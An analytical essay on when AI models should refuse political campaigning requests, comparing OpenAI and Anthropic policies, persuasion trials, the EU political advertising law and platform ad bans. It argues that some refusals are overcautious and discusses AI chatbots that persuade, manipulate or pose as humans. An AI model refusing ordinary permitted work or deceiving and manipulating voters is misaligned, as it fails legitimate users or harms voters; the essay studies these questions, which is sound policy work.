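A council candidate might want one leaflet in three versions, for renters, parents and pensioners. If a general leaflet would win her 30 votes and tailoring makes it 10% more effective, she gains three more. A refusal would make her spend an evening on the work or pay a designer, just to prevent three people from being persuaded by something true. The real risk is that she promises renters one thing and pensioners the opposite. A model asked for all three versions together can detect the contradiction and flag only that.

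A housing charity might ask an AI model for a script that volunteers can use on doorsteps to support a ballot measure funding a shelter. A refusal would not hurt the charity much, because writing is a small part of the cost of canvassing. But it would also prevent no identifiable harm, since a person delivers the script and the resident can shut the door.

The hardest case is a campaign that uploads a voter file and asks for 50,000 individually written texts. Ordinary texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 trial, which would mean 125 more votes from 50,000 recipients. If individual wording made the texts 10% more effective, it would add another 12 or 13 votes. The larger problem is that nobody will read the texts before they go out. In the British chatbot experiments, 19% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate. At that rate, 50,000 texts with one claim each would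 include 9,500 errors. A model limited to approved material should make far fewer errors, but checking each text for 20 seconds would still take one person about 278 hours.

A campaign could have a model write 20 versions of an advert, check them all in an afternoon, and let software choose who gets which. This would probably work almost as well as finer targeting, because Tappin and colleagues found that matching adverts to several traits worked no better than matching them to one. Limiting campaigns to as many versions as people can check would remove most of the danger and keep most of the benefit. OpenAI bars segmented messages even after a person has reviewed them.

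Another campaign has bought data suggesting that a particular woman has cancer, and wants a message telling her that the opponent will take away her treatment. No trial has measured how well such messages work. Even if the message doesn't change her vote, the campaign has frightened her using private information she never gave it. Anthropic lists lack of consent and the vulnerability of the person affected as factors that weigh towards refusing, and it defines manipulation as influence that bypasses someone's rational agency. Few people would have an honest reason to send this request. One exception would be a patients' group writing to members who have told it about their illness. A candidate's general leaflet on cancer care would be a different request.

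Bots that pose as neighbours are an easier case. People think worse of campaigns that contact them through AI, and they discount a chatbot that seems partisan. A campaign therefore has a motive to hide what the bot is, and hiding it removes one of voters' defences. Almost nobody needs a bot like this for an honest purpose. A campaign might have a model play a grumpy neighbour so volunteers can practise, but they know what they are talking to. Anthropic also forbids businesses from having Claude claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

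False voting information shows why the decision to refuse can't depend only on how much AI adds. Anyone can write "the election is now on Wednesday" without a language model, so AI adds little beyond translation and variety. The size of the effect on turnout is also unknown, and researchers couldn't ethically measure it by sending voters the wrong date. But if 50,000 people received such a text and one in 500 missed the election because of it, 100 people would lose their chance to vote, with no remedy after the polls closed. Refusing these requests rarely hinders honest users, though an election official might occasionally want examples for training staff.

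| Request | Should a model refuse? | OpenAI allows it | Anthropic allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaflet in three versions | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| A charity's canvassing script | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50,000 individually written texts | Yes, if nobody can check them or they use sensitive data | No | Apparently yes |
| Messages built on a person's fears or illness | Yes | No | Probably not |
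| Bots posing as neighbours | Yes | No | No |
| False voting information | Yes | No | No |

The companies' rules fit the danger well where a request involves deception or exploitation. OpenAI is too strict about the leaflet. Anthropic may be too relaxed about the texts, because its ban on false information covers each error but doesn't require anyone to check the texts before sending them.

### Looser or stricter

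People who want looser rules can point to the small measured gains from tailoring. GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its general ones, and personal information added less than half a point to the effect of a chatbot conversation. These are old models, and a newer one may understand voters better. That is a good reason for caution, but a developer could test it quite cheaply. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored and general messages with 8,587 participants. At a dollar a response, repeating the experiment with a current model would cost less than $10,000. Measuring the difference to within half a point would take about 20 times as many people and cost roughly $170,000. A company that keeps a ban because the effect is unknown should be willing to pay for that larger experiment.

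OpenAI's newer reason for the ban is to give society time to adapt. The company has not said what adaptation would look like, so no evidence could show that the ban has served its purpose.

The strictest rules also cover much ordinary campaigning. *Benefits of “Microtargeting”* (2021), written by Alex Baiocco for the Institute for Free Speech, an American advocacy group, argues that cheap targeting helps newcomers compete with well-known incumbents and lets campaigns reach people in their first language. Baiocco was defending targeted online adverts, and he offers more argument than data. His point about language applies even more strongly to AI, which can translate a leaflet into Vietnamese for a candidate who can't afford a translator.

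It's less clear that AI would narrow the gap between rich and poor campaigns. Rich campaigns can afford to test many AI-written adverts and air the best one more often. But a ban by one developer doesn't hold them back much, because they can hire engineers to run a downloadable model. The candidate who relies on ChatGPT has no engineers, so a ban may leave her further behind.

Chatbots are a stronger reason for caution. Once people were talking to them, chatbots changed far more minds than most adverts do. Only about 1% of people now reply to a campaign's texts, which keeps the total effect small, but more may become willing to talk. This supports rules about what automated persuaders must disclose and how accurate they must be, rather than a ban on tailoring, since chatbots kept nearly all of their effect without personal data.

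Even a tiny effect can decide a very close election, whether it comes from AI, bad weather or a better printed leaflet. Arizona's 2022 race for attorney general ended with a margin of 280 votes, fewer than AI added in the middle case. If both candidates can use the same tools, much of AI's effect cancels out. Cheating is more serious when the margin is narrow, but honest persuasion is still legitimate.

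Privacy is different because the harm can occur without changing a vote, as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data showed. Defenders of looser rules can fairly argue that data protection law should deal with the collection and sale of data, but a model can also create sensitive information that nobody had collected, for example by inferring from a person's purchases that she is ill. OpenAI separately restricts the use of its tools to infer sensitive attributes or profile people, and this rule would protect voters even if the company dropped its ban on campaigning.

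Average effects may also hide harm to particular people. When OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a core risk, Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be gravely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Most persuasion trials use paid adults, so their results would reveal little about these groups. Her concern is a stronger reason to test models for persuasion and protect vulnerable users than to stop a candidate from using AI to write three leaflets.

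Developers also want to appear neutral. Anthropic includes reputational, legal and political damage to itself among the harms Claude should consider. A company could be accused of bias if its model wrote one party's attack texts, especially if the model refused a similar request from the other party, and a blanket ban avoids such unequal treatment.

Anthropic tests whether Claude treats views from across the political spectrum with equal depth, and reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. A model can do well on this test of neutrality and still write leaflets for rival candidates, much as a printing firm does. Anthropic would then have to show that Claude helps both sides equally. If the company prefers a ban because that is easier to defend, it should say so instead of implying that tailored leaflets threaten democracy.

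### Where to draw the line

Tailoring has the weakest support of the possible grounds for refusal. A ban on tailored messages would stop the council candidate but allow a general message that persuades more people. Tailoring that uses sensitive data is the exception, because using that data can wrong the person whatever effect the message has.

The scale of a campaign affects how much damage a bad message could do, but it is a poor guide to whether the message is bad. Showing one truthful television advert to three million people is campaigning on a far larger scale than sending 50,000 texts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guide to how its models should behave, rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" and damage to participation in civic life. In that wording, large scale makes manipulation worse, but under the company's election rules it is a reason to forbid even campaign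 messages that manipulate nobody. Scale would work better as a trigger for checks, because errors increase with the number of texts but the number of staff who might catch them does not.

The evidence best supports refusing to help campaigns deceive voters while allowing honest targeting. The chatbot trials showed that voters are poor at spotting false claims, and honest campaigns lose little if a model refuses to lie for them. Fraud cases show how much the harm of targeting depends on the lie. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf. A candidate could write honestly to the same men about the municipal golf course without harming anyone.

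A model can't always recognize deception, because it may lack the information to check a claim, such as that a councillor voted against a new clinic. It can still refuse to invent endorsements or quotations, and it can prompt the user for a source. Selective truth is harder to restrict, because every campaign leaves out facts that help its opponent, and a rule against doing so would forbid campaigning.

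Automated conversation is the other use of AI with measured effects large enough to justify special rules. Campaign staff also can't supervise thousands of conversations at once. These facts justify conditions on campaign chatbots, such as disclosure, a restricted set of sources and regular checks of what the chatbot has told people, but not a complete ban while so few voters reply.

### Europe's law on targeted political adverts

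The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which took full effect in October 2025, restricts the use of personal data in online political advertising. Advertisers may use such data to choose who sees an advert only if they collected it directly from those people and got their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Even with consent, advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data, a legal category that includes health, religion and political opinions. They also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age.

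These conditions rule out most of what American campaigns do online with a voter file and purchased consumer data. The law exempts newsletters and other messages to a party's members and subscribers, as long as the party does not use personal data to narrow the audience further. It does not restrict what adverts say, so the council candidate could still print three versions of her leaflet and hand them out in different streets.

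Advertisers who target people must explain why a person is seeing an advert, including whether they used AI to target or deliver it. This duty does not cover AI that only wrote the text. They must also keep records of their methods and publish a yearly assessment of the risks to people's rights.

Hardly anyone has seen how these rules work on the largest platforms, because Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). The withdrawal also affected charities and think tanks (Euronews, 2025). According to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*, even fact-checkers can no longer pay to promote articles that touch on public policy.

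Political adverts did not disappear. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban?* reports that NEM, a group linked to Hungary's then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, spent at least €200,000 on 183 political adverts on Meta's platforms before the country's election in April 2026. Meta recognized 84% of them as political, but often only after many voters had seen them. Academics in Cyprus who searched the platforms' advert libraries told Tech Policy Press that political adverts "are not yet a well policed environment". The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Irish politicians' adverts were still appearing in September 2026, and that Meta rejected them when someone pointed them out.

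The adverts that remained were harder to study. Liberties (2026), a European civil liberties group, found that if Meta did not classify an advert as political, the public could not see the usual information about its cost and targeting. Google's library listed no breaches, so Arning could not tell whether YouTube had carried political adverts. A ban by an AI developer could also make campaigns' use of its models harder to study, because a company that officially has no campaign customers has no reason to report what they do.

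Observers disagree about who benefited. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the withdrawal helped Germany's far-right AfD. Parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for only 2.75% of this, and the Greens spent around ten times as much. Centrist parties therefore lost a way to reach voters when the adverts stopped, while the AfD kept its large unpaid following. Spending followed a similar pattern elsewhere. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc found that centrist parties accounted for at least half of the spending on Meta in eight of ten countries.

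In Hungary the big spender was Orbán's party, Fidesz, which paid €5.4 million for political adverts during the 2024 European elections. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking outlet Lakmusz consider the shutdown a net benefit because it disrupted the party's propaganda. The same ban can therefore favour opposite sides, depending on who was buying adverts before.

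Neither account shows that votes changed. Who Targets Me thinks the loss of adverts probably helped to shape September's state election in Saxony-Anhalt, but nobody can observe what the result would have been with them. The closest experiment, in which Meta removed political adverts from American users' feeds in 2020, detected no effect on votes but was too imprecise to rule one out.

Campaign staff in Germany have mostly adapted. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, interviewed campaigners from several parties before three state elections. They had moved money into events, regional newspapers and posters. Saxony-Anhalt had 40,000 more posters than at its previous election. Many campaigners missed being able to target ads by location, which had let candidates advertise only to people in their own constituency. The platforms' withdrawal also ended this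 practice, although it is among the least intrusive uses of data.

OpenAI's ban is more like this withdrawal than like the law. A company that has to make complicated distinctions between acceptable and harmful political messages finds it simpler to refuse them all, and groups willing to hide their purpose carry on. OpenAI's ban probably prevents even less, because a campaign can replace ChatGPT with another model far more easily than it can replace the audience of Facebook and YouTube.

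The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a meeting with interested groups for 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the law and discuss how to make it clearer and easier to follow.

### Disclosure, audits and closing accounts

An honest campaign could disclose its use of AI in one sentence. Requiring this would deal with bots posing as neighbours without affecting the leaflet or the charity's script. Disclosure may also make AI less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand's warning cut an AI's persuasive effect by almost half, though a label that mentions only AI would probably reduce it less. Since voters dislike AI outreach, campaigns will be tempted to omit the label, so lawmakers would need to set a penalty and assign someone to check.

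A company could slant its own chatbot, and outside audits address that danger where refusals cannot. Anthropic has released its method and data for testing even-handedness so that others can repeat the tests, and it has asked three outside organizations to review how its models handle political conversations.

Auditors can also check whether models follow their developers' rules, as *SpecEval* (2025) did for 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. Both scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and the two figures don't show which is safer because each company wrote its own rules. But a score from outsiders is more useful to the public than a company's promise, particularly if auditors repeat the test with each new release.

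The Hungarian election showed that a platform can recognize political adverts and still fail to stop them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) followed a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok, which ran 121 paid adverts for five AI-generated political videos over 50 days. Meta's software correctly classified every advert as political, but Meta removed adverts one at a time and didn't act against the page that kept placing them. In 96% of the cases observed, the page published the same video again on the day the previous advert ended or the day after. Google did worse, removing none of the 15 adverts that researchers reported to it.

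A chatbot that judges each request separately has the same weakness. The developer can see the whole account, so it could look for thousands of near-identical requests with different names. It could then ask the customer to explain, and close the account if the texts are deceptive. Honest campaigns could register in advance, as political advertisers on Meta have had to do since 2018, so that they are less likely to lose access by mistake in the week before polling day.

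This kind of monitoring requires the developer to analyse what a party's staff write, including plans they would not want a rival or a government to read. Limiting the first check to volume and repetition would expose less, but it would miss small operations. The developer also can't monitor a campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Only the phone companies and platforms that deliver such a campaign's messages could notice the pattern.
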